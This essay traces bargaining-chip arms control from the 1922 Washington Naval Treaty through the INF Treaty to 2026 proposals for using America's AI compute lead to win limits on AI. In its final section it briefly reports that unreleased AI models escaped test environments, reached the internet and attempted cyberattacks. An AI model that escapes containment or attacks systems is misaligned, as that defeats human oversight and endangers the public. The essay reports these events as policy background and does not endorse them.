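Buckley dismisses as nonsense critics' later complaint that Hughes had given away American naval supremacy, because that supremacy was only potential and depended on Congress paying for it. The Americans also made diplomatic gains. The Anglo-Japanese Alliance ended, and in agreements reached alongside the conference Japan promised to withdraw from Siberia and from China's Shantung province. Henry Cabot Lodge made part of the link between these gains and the naval limits explicit by insisting that the Senate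 approve the four-power treaty, which replaced the alliance, before the naval treaty.

### Domestic politics and the American offer

Dingman concluded in 1976 that the United States had shaped its proposal "primarily for domestic political reasons." His 2010 U.S. Naval Institute article makes the same argument about Harding. The president had won a record majority of the popular vote, but many considered him a lightweight, and the fight over the League of Nations had left his party bitterly divided. He needed to recover the lead from Borah. Buckley similarly argues that the Republicans had done well by attacking Wilson's foreign policy and now had to produce one of their own.

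If this explanation is right, Hughes would have designed the offer to appeal to Congress and the voters, even at the expense of his admirals. He did, and only one senator voted against the naval treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved it unanimously after a few hours' discussion. Neither that committee nor the House Committee on Naval Affairs held hearings, so officers who opposed the treaty never had a chance to testify.

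The argument is less convincing for the countries that had to accept the offer. Gamble praises Dingman's detailed account of British policy but finds it "unduly concerned with parochial interests," and instead stresses the cabinet's declining faith in battleships. In Japan, Kato had good domestic political reasons to stop building, but not to accept 60 percent.

May mentions Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) among the studies behind a Cold War debate in which political scientists drew two cautionary lessons from the conference. Governments should not sign agreements that lack lasting public support, and they should not assume that public opinion restrains a rival as much as it restrains them. The Diet's record partly supports the second lesson, since the Diet funded the eight-eight fleet with far less argument than Congress had over the American program.

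### How much depended on skill and timing

Maurer argues that an agreement had become likely by the summer of 1921, but not the one Hughes obtained. That would explain why most well-informed people were surprised. Maurer also points to Lloyd George's decision to stay in London. Churchill urged him to go, and the British ambassador advised that his presence for even a few days might decide whether the conference succeeded. Lloyd George told Frances Stevenson, his secretary and mistress, that he hated the idea. Sir William Tyrrell, a senior Foreign Office official, accused him of "wrecking tactics."

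Lloyd George's absence from the conference is only weak evidence that he didn't expect a triumph. He would probably have wanted some of the credit for one, but the negotiations over Ireland could have kept him at home anyway.

The difference between the General Board's plan and Hughes's is much better evidence. Within a few weeks in October 1921, the same government, with the same ships and Congress, considered a limit of a million tons and then one of about half that. American wealth and European debt did not change in those weeks, so although they can explain why a deal was possible, they cannot explain why Hughes offered the deeper cut. Buckley credits Harding and Hughes with turning a program that neither Congress nor the public wanted to continue from "a potential weakness into a diplomatic asset."

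Most accounts treat the conference as an American achievement. In *Far Eastern questions*, a doctoral thesis on British diplomacy, Capistrano (2022) argues that this is partly what the British intended. Their diplomats had a reason to let the Americans appear to lead, and they mediated between Washington and Tokyo behind the scenes. Balfour drafted two treaties, one on relations among the three powers and one on China. Capistrano also argues that none of the Washington treaties could have emerged without a wider settlement covering several issues at once.

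Capistrano had also planned to use American and Japanese archives, but the pandemic prevented this. British files naturally show British diplomats at work, so the thesis may give them too much credit. The argument that the treaties depended on one another is easier to accept, because Hughes and Kato tied the ratio to the Pacific bases and the four-power treaty. A negotiator who could offer only battleships would have had less room to reach agreement.

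### If the conference had failed

In *The Collapse of British Power* (1972), Corelli Barnett argued that Britain would have been better off if the conference had failed, because it could then have balanced the growing American navy by renewing its alliance with Japan and building more ships. Maurer reports that Barnett called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history."

The tonnages in Hughes's proposal give Barnett's argument some support. Britain and Japan together had about 1.37 million tons of newer ships and ships being built or on order, against 1.12 million for the United States. As allies, they could have stayed ahead even if Congress had paid for every American ship.

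But Britain could not count on keeping its alliance with Japan. Canada feared American retaliation if Britain were drawn into a quarrel between Japan and the United States, and Gamble thinks the Imperial Conference of 1921 had already ruled out renewal against American opposition. Rejecting a popular disarmament plan to arm alongside Japan would also have given Harding the argument he needed to get the American ships through Congress. Twelve new capital ships, the upper end of Maurer's range, would have cost Britain about £113 million at the Admiralty's 1921 estimates, well above the Royal Navy's entire budget for that year. Britain would have been spending that money to arm against the country that held its war debt.

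Barnett wrote after Japan had captured Singapore and Britain had lost much of its empire. No one knows whether an alliance would have restrained Japan in the 1930s. It could as easily have tied Britain to Japanese expansion in China.

Failure at the conference would have tested Harding's belief that a foreign refusal would persuade Congress to pay for the ships. If he was right, the United States would have had the strongest modern fleet in the world by about 1925. If he was only partly right, the result could have been worse for the country than the treaty. If Congress had paid for only the three unfinished Colorado-class ships while Japan completed *Mutsu* and the four ships it had laid down, Japan's tonnage in newer ships would have been about 85 percent of America's. This estimate assumes that the five Japanese ships matched the average size of the seven on Hughes's list.

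The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison believed that the United States would have been better prepared for the Pacific war if it had never signed a naval treaty. Yet the ships of the 1916 program would have been some seventeen years old when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Buckley points out that the battleships the Navy eventually built in their place cost slightly more but were more modern and powerful.

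Japan had the most to lose financially. An American naval writer, reprinted by Teaching American History, wrote in 1922 that internal conditions had forced Japan to attend as much as foreign pressure had. The writer could not have seen Japanese government papers, but Asada's later work on Kato supports the financial part of the claim. If the conference had failed, Japan would also have lost the freeze on American and British bases, but it would have avoided a ratio that many of its officers considered humiliating. Their resentment later did real damage. Even so, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Japanese historians writing after 1945 tended to remember the treaty years as a time when their country prospered and grew stronger.

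Maurer warns that Britain and the United States might have entered a cold war, though the openness of their political systems made fighting unlikely. That scenario depends on both countries completing their projected battleships. A slower and more expensive rivalry seems more probable, with each country finishing the ships that were furthest along and arguing every year about the rest.

### How leverage and exhaustion can both be true

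A government tired of paying for battleships might still have refused the American offer if it thought Congress was about to stop paying for them too. Its choice depended on how likely the Americans were to keep building and on how much it could build itself.

The table gives rough numbers for this choice, assuming that if Britain or Japan refuses, Congress either stops all work or finishes all fifteen ships. The middle columns show each country's strength in newer ships for every 10 American tons, using the tonnages in Hughes's proposal. The last column shows the probability of Congress finishing its ships above which Hughes's final ratio, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan, is better than the average result of refusing.

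| After refusing | If Congress stops | If Congress finishes | Chance needed to make the treaty better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain builds nothing new | 12.1 | 5.4 | 31 percent |
| Britain completes its four battle cruisers | 15.5 | 6.9 | 64 percent |
| Japan completes only *Mutsu* | 6.7 | 3.0 | 18 percent |
| Japan completes all seven new ships | 11.8 | 5.3 | 89 percent |

The last two rows show that if Japan could afford all seven ships, it should have accepted 60 percent only if it was nearly certain that Congress would pay for the American program. If Japan's money ran out after *Mutsu*, a one-in-five chance that Congress would pay was enough. Britain's figures show the same pattern. The less a country could afford to build, the less convincing the American threat had to be, so a program that Congress might never have funded could still worry the British and Japanese governments.

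No minister worked through the problem like this, and the calculation leaves out a lot. It omits the money a country would save by accepting the treaty, which made acceptance more attractive. It also treats Congress's decision as independent of what other countries did, although British or Japanese building would have made American building more likely. Both omissions make the required chances look too high.

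The middle columns also help explain why the Americans settled for parity. If Congress had stopped paying while Britain and Japan finished their ships on Hughes's list, the United States would have had the weakest of the three modern battle fleets, with 10 tons for every 15.5 British and 11.8 Japanese. An administration unsure of Congress had good reason to accept equality with Britain and a clear lead over Japan.

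All three countries could therefore be tired of the race but differ in how long they could sustain it. The United States was far richer than either rival. Congress could refuse money in 1922 and approve it in 1924, but Japan could not triple its income in that time. Britain was between the two. Maurer cites 1991 work by the historian John Ferris that emphasizes how strong Britain still was when it faced the American challenge. Britain had the means to build if its ministers chose to, and it left the conference with equality with the United States.

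The treaty ratios follow the same order as the countries' staying power. Japan ranked below Britain, and France, which had neither the money nor the ships, ranked well below Japan. But the number of ships each navy had in November 1921 gives much the same order, so the ratios cannot show how much staying power mattered. The decision of the admirals in Tokyo is better evidence, because they accepted less than 70 percent of American tonnage in the expectation that they would lose a longer building race.

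## Later attempts to build weapons in order to bargain them away

At least four more times between 1927 and 1987, the United States built or planned weapons partly to trade them away. As with the battleships, the questions are whether the government would have finished the weapons if the talks had failed, whether the rival could match them, whether each side could check what the other gave up, and whether the government was still willing to give up its weapons when a deal was on offer.

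### Fifteen American cruisers, 1927–1930

The 1922 treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited, and the Geneva conference broke up in August 1927 without agreeing on a limit. The Americans had wanted heavy cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The British had wanted about seventy cruisers, most of them smaller ships with 6-inch guns to guard trade routes.

The General Board then asked for 71 ships, including 25 heavy cruisers and 32 submarines, at a cost of $725 million, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994). Peace groups flooded Congress with letters, and the Navy reduced its request to 15 heavy cruisers and one aircraft carrier. Fanning puts the cost of this program at $224 million, but the spending ceilings in the U.S. Congress's *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929) total $274 million.

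The House passed the bill on March 17, 1928, with 58 members against, according to a cable headed *U.S. NAV BILL*. In May the Senate set it aside by 44 votes to 22, which the Evening Post's *American Navy* (1928) reported as a defeat. The Senate passed the bill in the next session, on February 4, 1929, by 68 votes to 12, according to Voteview's *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 152*.

Harding had expected in 1921 that a failed conference would persuade Congress to pay for ships. The cruiser votes are the closest test of that belief, and they partly support it. Representative Charles Abernathy of North Carolina said he would have voted against new ships if the Geneva conference had not failed. But the Senate acted only after a second quarrel. In the summer of 1928 Britain and France privately agreed to propose limits on the heavy cruisers the Americans wanted but not on the light ones the British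 wanted. The news leaked and infuriated Washington. The cruiser bill became law eighteen months after Geneva, with fewer than a quarter of the ships the admirals had requested.

In Section 4 of the law, Congress allowed the president to suspend any of the construction if the United States signed a further naval agreement, and asked him to encourage one. The Spectator (1928) reported that the clause was already in the bill when the committee chairman introduced it.

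President Herbert Hoover, who took office in March 1929, weakened the threat within months by holding up three of the first five cruisers before any agreement existed. He left alone the two that private yards had under contract. This time the president was reluctant to build, as Congress had been in 1921. The chairman of the Senate's naval committee denied that Hoover had the power to hold up the ships, according to TIME's *National Affairs*.

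Britain was well ahead in cruisers, so it did not need to match the act at once. TIME counted 400,300 tons of modern British cruisers built, under construction or about to be started, against 255,000 American. Ramsay MacDonald, who became prime minister in June 1929, had told an American socialist that he would "let America build ships so that she packed the Atlantic" without doing anything to restore parity. Lord Grey had taken much the same view of the American battleships ten years earlier.

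Cruisers were hard to compare, so in April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson suggested a "yardstick," a formula based on displacement, guns and perhaps speed. MacDonald thought one large cruiser equaled anywhere from two and a half to four and a half small ones, a range too wide to be of much use. The negotiators dropped the formula and set a separate limit for heavy cruisers.

The London treaty of April 1930 allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. The Americans already had eight built or under construction, and the fifteen in the act would have brought the total to twenty-three, so they gave up five of those fifteen. Britain reduced its total requirement from seventy cruisers to fifty.

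Giving up even five was a struggle. The General Board had wanted 21, and its supporters believed that at least 70 percent of naval officers disagreed with Admiral William Pratt, the adviser who favored a compromise. Shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against agreement at Geneva. After Shearer sued for more money, Hoover used the scandal to turn opinion against the shipbuilders.

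The act alone explains the treaty poorly. A larger American fleet gave the Admiralty a reason to ask for more cruisers, yet the Admiralty settled for fewer. The change of governments explains this better, since MacDonald and Hoover both wanted a deal and were willing to overrule their admirals. But relations had started to improve before MacDonald took office. In February 1929 the Conservative foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, admitted that he had lacked a policy since Geneva, and he began seeking talks with Washington. *From Enmity to Cooperation* (1992) questions the usual story that Labour's arrival ended the quarrel, and quotes the historian Max Beloff, who thought that American opinion changed first.

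The act probably made a settlement more urgent, and it gave Hoover ships he could offer to cut. It did not win superiority for the United States, although Hall (1982) argues in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* that the naval treaties let Britain gracefully give up its supremacy under the name of parity.

### Safeguard and the treaty of 1972

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to limit ABMs by agreement, partly to avoid the expense, but Moscow at first refused. It agreed to talks in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to start deploying an American system. The timing suggests the vote helped, though Moscow was also close to matching the American missile force and had more to gain from a freeze than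 before.

In March 1969 Richard Nixon's administration proposed Safeguard, a missile-defense system with twelve sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted all twelve sites but concluded that Congress would not pay for them soon. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they then began to favor a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had funded. Harding's administration had likewise sought limits in 1921 when it doubted that Congress would keep paying for its building program.

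In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two missile-defense sites for each country, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once. The Soviets would have been happy with a treaty on defenses alone, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate both. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, and an accompanying five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

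Safeguard probably helped the Americans obtain the freeze on launchers, even though Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole system. The Soviets had an ABM system around Moscow, but the Americans were ahead in computers and electronics. Soviet planners had to consider what Congress might fund in five or ten years, just as the British Admiralty had in 1921.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the talks succeeded where a proposed freeze had failed in 1964 because satellites had become good enough for each side to count the other's launchers without inspectors.

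Laird and Packard were reluctant to give up the system. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missile silos instead of cities, and Laird and Packard began to regret the offer that Moscow had just accepted. In 1971 the Defense Department wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later lowered the demand to two for one, while the Soviets insisted on equal numbers. The department then proposed a new system with thousands of small interceptors, but Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, refused to ask for it.

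*The Purposes of Arms Control* explains the outcome as a bargain inside the American government. Officials who thought missile defenses dangerous got strict limits immediately. Those who wanted them kept the right to do research, test components and withdraw from the treaty. President George W. Bush used the withdrawal clause in 2001, almost thirty years later.

The two governments cut the limit to one site each in 1974. Even with a treaty signed, the United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in October 1975, at a total program cost of roughly $6 billion. The House voted to close it almost immediately.

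### Cruise missiles, the chip that Washington kept

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that can fly low enough to escape most radar. Laird asked for money to develop a long-range version in June 1972, weeks after the ABM Treaty was signed. In 1973, when the Pentagon was losing interest in launching such missiles from aircraft, Kissinger urged it to continue so that he would have something to trade in the next round of talks, SALT II.

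Soviet negotiators wanted to limit cruise missiles. But by early 1976, when Kissinger was exploring a compromise in Moscow, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the limits he had in mind, and President Gerald Ford set the deal aside in an election year. By several accounts, Kissinger complained that he had not expected the military to fall in love with the weapon.

Cruise missiles had improved and were cheap compared with a bomber. In June 1977 President Jimmy Carter canceled the B-1 bomber and chose to put cruise missiles on old B-52s. After that, he could not bargain the missiles away without giving up his replacement for the B-1.

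The SALT II treaty of June 1979 permitted air-launched cruise missiles and set a ceiling that included the aircraft carrying them. A protocol delayed deployment of the long-range ground- and sea-launched versions only until the end of 1981. The Senate never voted on the treaty. The Air Force eventually bought more than 1,700 air-launched missiles, and the Soviet Union deployed its own during the 1980s.

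The program should have worked, judging by the first two questions, since the Americans were plainly willing to build the missiles and the Soviets were several years behind. It failed mainly because the Americans stopped wanting to trade the missiles away. Limits on them would also have been hard to verify, because the missiles were small and easy to hide, and the nuclear and conventional versions looked much alike.

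### NATO's missiles in Europe and the zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On December 12, 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) in five European countries starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. Because NATO told Moscow in advance what might prevent the deployment, the missiles were an unusually clear bargaining chip.

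On November 18, 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their missiles of this type. Several officials expected Moscow to reject this "zero option," much as Lodge had expected Britain and Japan to reject Harding's offer. The Soviets would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles already in service in return for the United States giving up missiles that did not yet exist.

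For two years Moscow could hope that the Europeans would stop the deployment themselves, because hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating against it. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce the missiles facing Europe to 162, the number Britain and France together had, if NATO deployed none. On November 22, 1983, the West German parliament approved the deployment by 286 votes to 226. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day, and Moscow moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

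The most alarming feature of the Pershings was that they could hit targets in the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes. The Soviets could add missiles in Europe, but they could not match this threat because no Soviet missile in Eastern Europe could reach the United States.

The Soviet Union agreed in January 1985 to resume negotiations, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader. Gorbachev at first made any agreement depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defense, the SDI, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. On December 8, he and Reagan signed a treaty banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

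Checking the ban was harder than counting silos because the missiles traveled on trucks. Coe and Vaynman describe how the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that they could not accept the same access to their own factories. The second round of talks produced a narrower scheme. Inspectors would watch a single production plant with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant but would not reveal the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that the military had been using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect anything of real military value.

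Those who credit the deployment can point out that Andropov offered a limit of 162 missiles, while Gorbachev accepted zero once the American missiles were in place. Gorbachev later compared the Pershings to a pistol held to his country's head. Those who credit Gorbachev can answer that his predecessors faced the same deployment and responded by leaving the talks and deploying more missiles. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he was willing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans would.

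I think the deployment determined what Gorbachev could get in return, but he accepted such uneven terms because of his own policies. Moscow had returned to the talks under his predecessor, which suggests that it would have negotiated anyway, but probably for a reduction instead of a ban. The 1922 treaty likewise resulted from both the American ships and Britain's change of mind about parity.

The treaty also shows that cruise missiles could be traded. The United States destroyed its ground-launched cruise missiles and kept those on aircraft and ships. The ground-launched missiles were based in countries where many voters wanted them gone, and no American service had made them central to its long-term plans.

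### The American threat of 2020

In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy for arms control, said the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion." The administration wanted to replace the New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with an agreement that also covered China and shorter-range weapons. China, whose arsenal was much smaller, refused to take part. In October Russia offered a one-year freeze on warheads, but the two governments could not agree on how to verify it.

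In early 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START unchanged for five years. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor.

Billingslea had little to back up his threat. The United States was already replacing its old missiles, bombers and submarines, but Congress had not funded an additional force that he could offer to cancel. China could also afford to respond. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. China probably had reasons other than his speech for this expansion, but the threat does not appear to have restrained it.

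### Why bargaining chips become hard to trade

The political scientists Robert Bresler and Robert Gray made the best-known objection to this tactic in *The Bargaining Chip and SALT* (1977). They argued that a weapon begun as a bargaining chip gains supporters and can no longer be traded away. Supporters make speeches in its favor, the government signs contracts and trains crews, and the armed services write the weapon into their plans.

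Cruise missiles fit this description very well, and the Pentagon's attempts to rescue Safeguard fit it in part. But Washington traded most of Safeguard, a third of the cruisers and the whole European deployment. Each had many opponents at home or in the countries where the weapons would be based. A program that barely survives its votes may be the easiest to trade, if the rival believes it will keep surviving them. The battleships of 1921 were in this position. There are too few cases to call this a rule, and weak support may also lead a rival to wait for the program to be cancelled.

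Whether a rival will respond to a threat also depends on what it wants from its own program. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) observes that threatening to add forces can help produce an agreement if the threat is tied to the rival's restraint. Such a threat does not work if the rival is determined to finish its own program, as Germany was with its battle fleet before 1914. The essay compares the Soviet-American arms race, which involved decades of negotiation, with the Anglo-French naval race of the nineteenth century, which involved none. It tests three explanations for the difference: how the rivals compared their forces, how much they knew about each other, and how closely they tied armaments to their wider relations. Only the last explains much of it. Hughes and Kato tied the naval ratio to a Pacific settlement, and Gorbachev's concessions on missiles were part of a broader opening to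 the West.

### Coe and Vaynman's model of monitoring

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments sign so few arms agreements when almost any arms race costs both sides money. They answer that it is hard to let each government see enough to know that the other is not cheating without revealing so much that one of them gains a military advantage.

In the basic model, one country might arm and the other might monitor it. Arming takes effort in each period and succeeds with a certain probability. The monitoring country may detect an attempt before it succeeds, and everyone can see when one succeeds. If the monitoring country finds cheating, the agreement ends and the cheater loses its benefits.

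Suppose an agreement saves the two countries 20 units between them, all of which can go to reward the country that might arm. Secret arming costs that country 1 unit a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year. Success would leave it 60 units better off than if the agreement had collapsed. Ignoring the discount for future gains, the temptation to cheat is 10 percent of 60, minus 1, or 5 units. The country loses the 20-unit reward if it succeeds or is caught, so the expected loss exceeds the temptation if the chance of detection is at least 17 percent.

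If the annual chance of success is 30 percent, the temptation rises to 17 units and the required chance of detection to 79 percent. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. Newspapers and spies were enough to monitor battleships, which took years to build in open yards, but not aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers.

Inspectors can make violations easier to detect, but they can also discover a state's weaknesses. Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to prove that he had disarmed would also have shown how to reach him. The British Admiralty had a milder version of this problem in 1932, when it feared inspectors would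 discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

The model has three possible outcomes. If outside observation is good enough, governments can agree without inspections, as they did on battleships in 1922 and missile silos in 1972. If they need inspections but can design them to protect other secrets, they can still agree, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1987. If the inspections would have to reveal too much, there is no deal. The model implies that if inspections never risked revealing too much, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because governments could make them more thorough.

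That conclusion is too strong for the naval cases. Governments could watch one another's shipyards equally easily in all four years, yet negotiations failed in 1919 and 1927 and succeeded in 1922 and 1930. The disputes were about rank and which kinds of cruiser to limit. Coe and Vaynman explain well why the powers limited warships and not aircraft, but not why they agreed on warships only in some years.

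Their inequality also has an implication for bargaining chips that they do not discuss. Suppose that the monitoring country threatens to build, and the threat makes a collapse of the agreement 10 units worse for the other country. Compared with a collapse, the value of keeping the agreement rises from 20 to 30 units, but the value of successful cheating also rises, from 60 to 70. If cheating has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 79 percent to 52 percent. A bargaining chip can therefore help to enforce a limit, but only if the monitoring country has some chance of detecting cheating before it succeeds. Otherwise the two increases cancel out and the threat does nothing to make the agreement hold.

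### When a threat produces limits and when it produces more weapons

In a second example, a government announces ten new missiles and offers to cancel them in return for a concession that its rival values at 3 units. The rival loses 1 unit for every missile by which it falls behind. It has three options. It can match all ten missiles for 7 units, but it has to start now, before it knows whether the first country will finish. It can also wait, or accept the deal and risk the first country keeping its missiles anyway.

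| Stage of the program | Chance of completion without a deal | Chance the owner keeps the deal | Rival's loss if it waits | Loss if it builds | Loss if it accepts limits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with funding in doubt | 20% | 95% | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | Wait |
| Under construction | 60% | 90% | 6 | 7 | 4 | Accept limits |
| Nearly complete, with strong support | 95% | 40% | 9.5 | 7 | 9 | Build |
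| Under construction, but cheap to match | 60% | 90% | 6 | 3 | 4 | Build |

The loss from waiting is ten missiles times the chance of completion, while the loss from accepting limits is the concession, plus ten missiles times the chance that the owner breaks the deal.

In the first row, the threat is too weak to be worth a concession, which was roughly Lord Grey's view of the American battleships in 1919. In the second row, it is strong enough, and the rival still trusts the owner to give up the weapons. In the third row, the threat is stronger still, but the rival builds its own weapons because it doubts that the owner will give up weapons that are almost ready and have powerful supporters. This row illustrates Bresler and Gray's objection with numbers. Soviet leaders watching the American cruise missile program in the late 1970s had good reason to think they were in this situation.

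In the last row, the threat fails because matching the missiles costs the rival only 3 units, less than the 4 it would lose by accepting limits. To change that result, the first country would have to ask for a smaller concession. If it asked for 1 unit instead of 3, the rival would lose only 2 by accepting limits and would take the deal, even though it could easily afford to build.

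## Proposals to use the American lead in AI compute to obtain limits

Since 2024, several American writers have discussed using a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) somewhat as Hughes used his unfinished battleships. Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips in large data centers, and the United States has far more of this computing capacity, called compute, than China. Some writers want Washington to use that lead to get limits on AI that bind both countries, while others want it to keep the lead and make no agreement. Most of these writers worry that someone will use AI as a weapon or that developers will lose control of it, and many think a close race makes both dangers worse.

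### Building data centers, withholding chips and selling them

Compute gives Washington three kinds of leverage, and arguments about "the lead" often run them together.

| Lever | Direct effect | What the United States could give up in a deal | Use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more at home | More American compute | Some of its own construction or AI training | Private companies are building with government backing |
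| Deny chips to China | Less Chinese compute | The restrictions | Export controls, extended to more rented compute in November 2026 |
| Sell chips to China | More Chinese compute | The chips themselves | Sales in return for a share of the revenue |

Of the proposed ways to use the American lead in AI compute, only building more of it at home resembles the US naval building program of 1916. The nearest equivalent in 1921 to denying a rival chips would have been a British ban on exporting the armor plate that Vickers had contracted to sell to Japan.

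If the government allows chips to be sold to China, it can no longer withhold them and will have trouble getting them back. Rented compute is easier to bargain with because the owner can cut it off. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares steering Chinese customers toward American cloud companies with strictly enforcing export controls. It estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027. The United States would have to double its own compute to get the same result by construction alone.

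So far, Washington has sold access to chips mainly for money. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). In December he allowed sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 chip, and FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) puts the government's share of the revenue at 25 percent. The payments came from American companies, so the sales were not a trade with Beijing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in return. He had already won a trade truce in October without offering any chips.

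China may not concede much in exchange for chips. Its government had signaled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that China's push for self-sufficiency began long before the American controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China could still want chips more advanced than the H200, the best it could buy under license.

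### Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterward

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made an influential early case for preserving the American lead. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists. He thought whoever had it first could gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps with a lead of only months. He considered a safety treaty "fanciful" because, in a close race, that advantage would tempt each government to break the treaty, and each would expect the other to do the same.

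Aschenbrenner contrasted this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building more could not overwhelm the other. Cheating can gain a government far more when both sides have disarmed to very low levels or when technology is changing quickly. He cited the Washington Naval Treaty as an example of such an unstable agreement.

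The treaty is a poor example of that danger. No signatory overtook the others with a secret battleship program, and none could easily have done so, because a battleship took about three years to build. Japan left the treaty openly. The argument is stronger for AI if progress is as fast as he expected. Coe and Vaynman's model supports it, since quick cheating requires closer monitoring.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead for safety instead of seeking a treaty. This would not require China's consent, but it would require a large enough lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could pause for six months to check that its systems were reliable and still be eighteen months ahead, while the same pause with a two-month lead would leave it four months behind a rival that kept going.

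He also proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Aschenbrenner thought China would have no other option, and he hoped the offer would discourage a last-minute attack on American AI projects.

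Hughes offered to scrap ships that were mostly less than half built. Aschenbrenner would finish the program first and then offer promises about how the United States would use it. China could do little to enforce those promises after losing the race, and a government that expected this might prefer to race harder or attack earlier. Aschenbrenner also believed that China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American research. If he was right, the United States might never be certain of winning.

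### Threatening to slow China down

Another proposal would start negotiations before anyone had won. By October 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI so that both countries agree to slow down. The obvious way to throttle it would be to tighten the restrictions on chips and rented compute.

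Japan accepted a 60 percent ratio in 1922, which partly contradicts their first claim, though many of its naval officers resented the ratio even with the freeze on Pacific bases. As Goldstein and Salib suggest, a lasting agreement with China would probably have to offer it more than an inferior position.

The threat to restrict China's compute can work as a bargaining chip only if the United States would stop restricting it once China agreed to slow its AI development. The United States has already imposed many of the restrictions it might threaten, so it would have to tighten them further or offer to lift some. Lifting them would give China more compute and make any later breach of the agreement more dangerous.

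Anthropic wants the controls for a different reason. According to Rhodium Group, the company thinks the United States has a limited time to use its lead before AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Anthropic favors speed limits on the most advanced AI but thinks the United States can safely adopt them only if China slows down too. Rhodium Group takes this as an argument for the strictest controls. That policy might slow both countries without a treaty, much as Aschenbrenner hoped to do by using up part of the lead. But the American slowdown would be safe, in Anthropic's view, only while the restrictions stayed in force, so Washington could not readily trade them away.

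Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued against tighter controls. He thought they would speed up China's effort to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. That dependence could give the United States leverage later, but only if China bought enough American chips, and Bessent's account of the H200 suggests that China was avoiding this. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wanted Chinese customers, so their forecasts warrant the same caution as the Admiralty's warnings about American battleships.

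### Keeping the lead and refusing to trade it

Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, accepts talks but not limits on American building. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall during the May 2026 Beijing summit, he proposed a "competition floor." The two countries would cooperate below it on AI weapons and on systems that escape human control, while above it the United States would compete as hard as it could and tighten its export controls.

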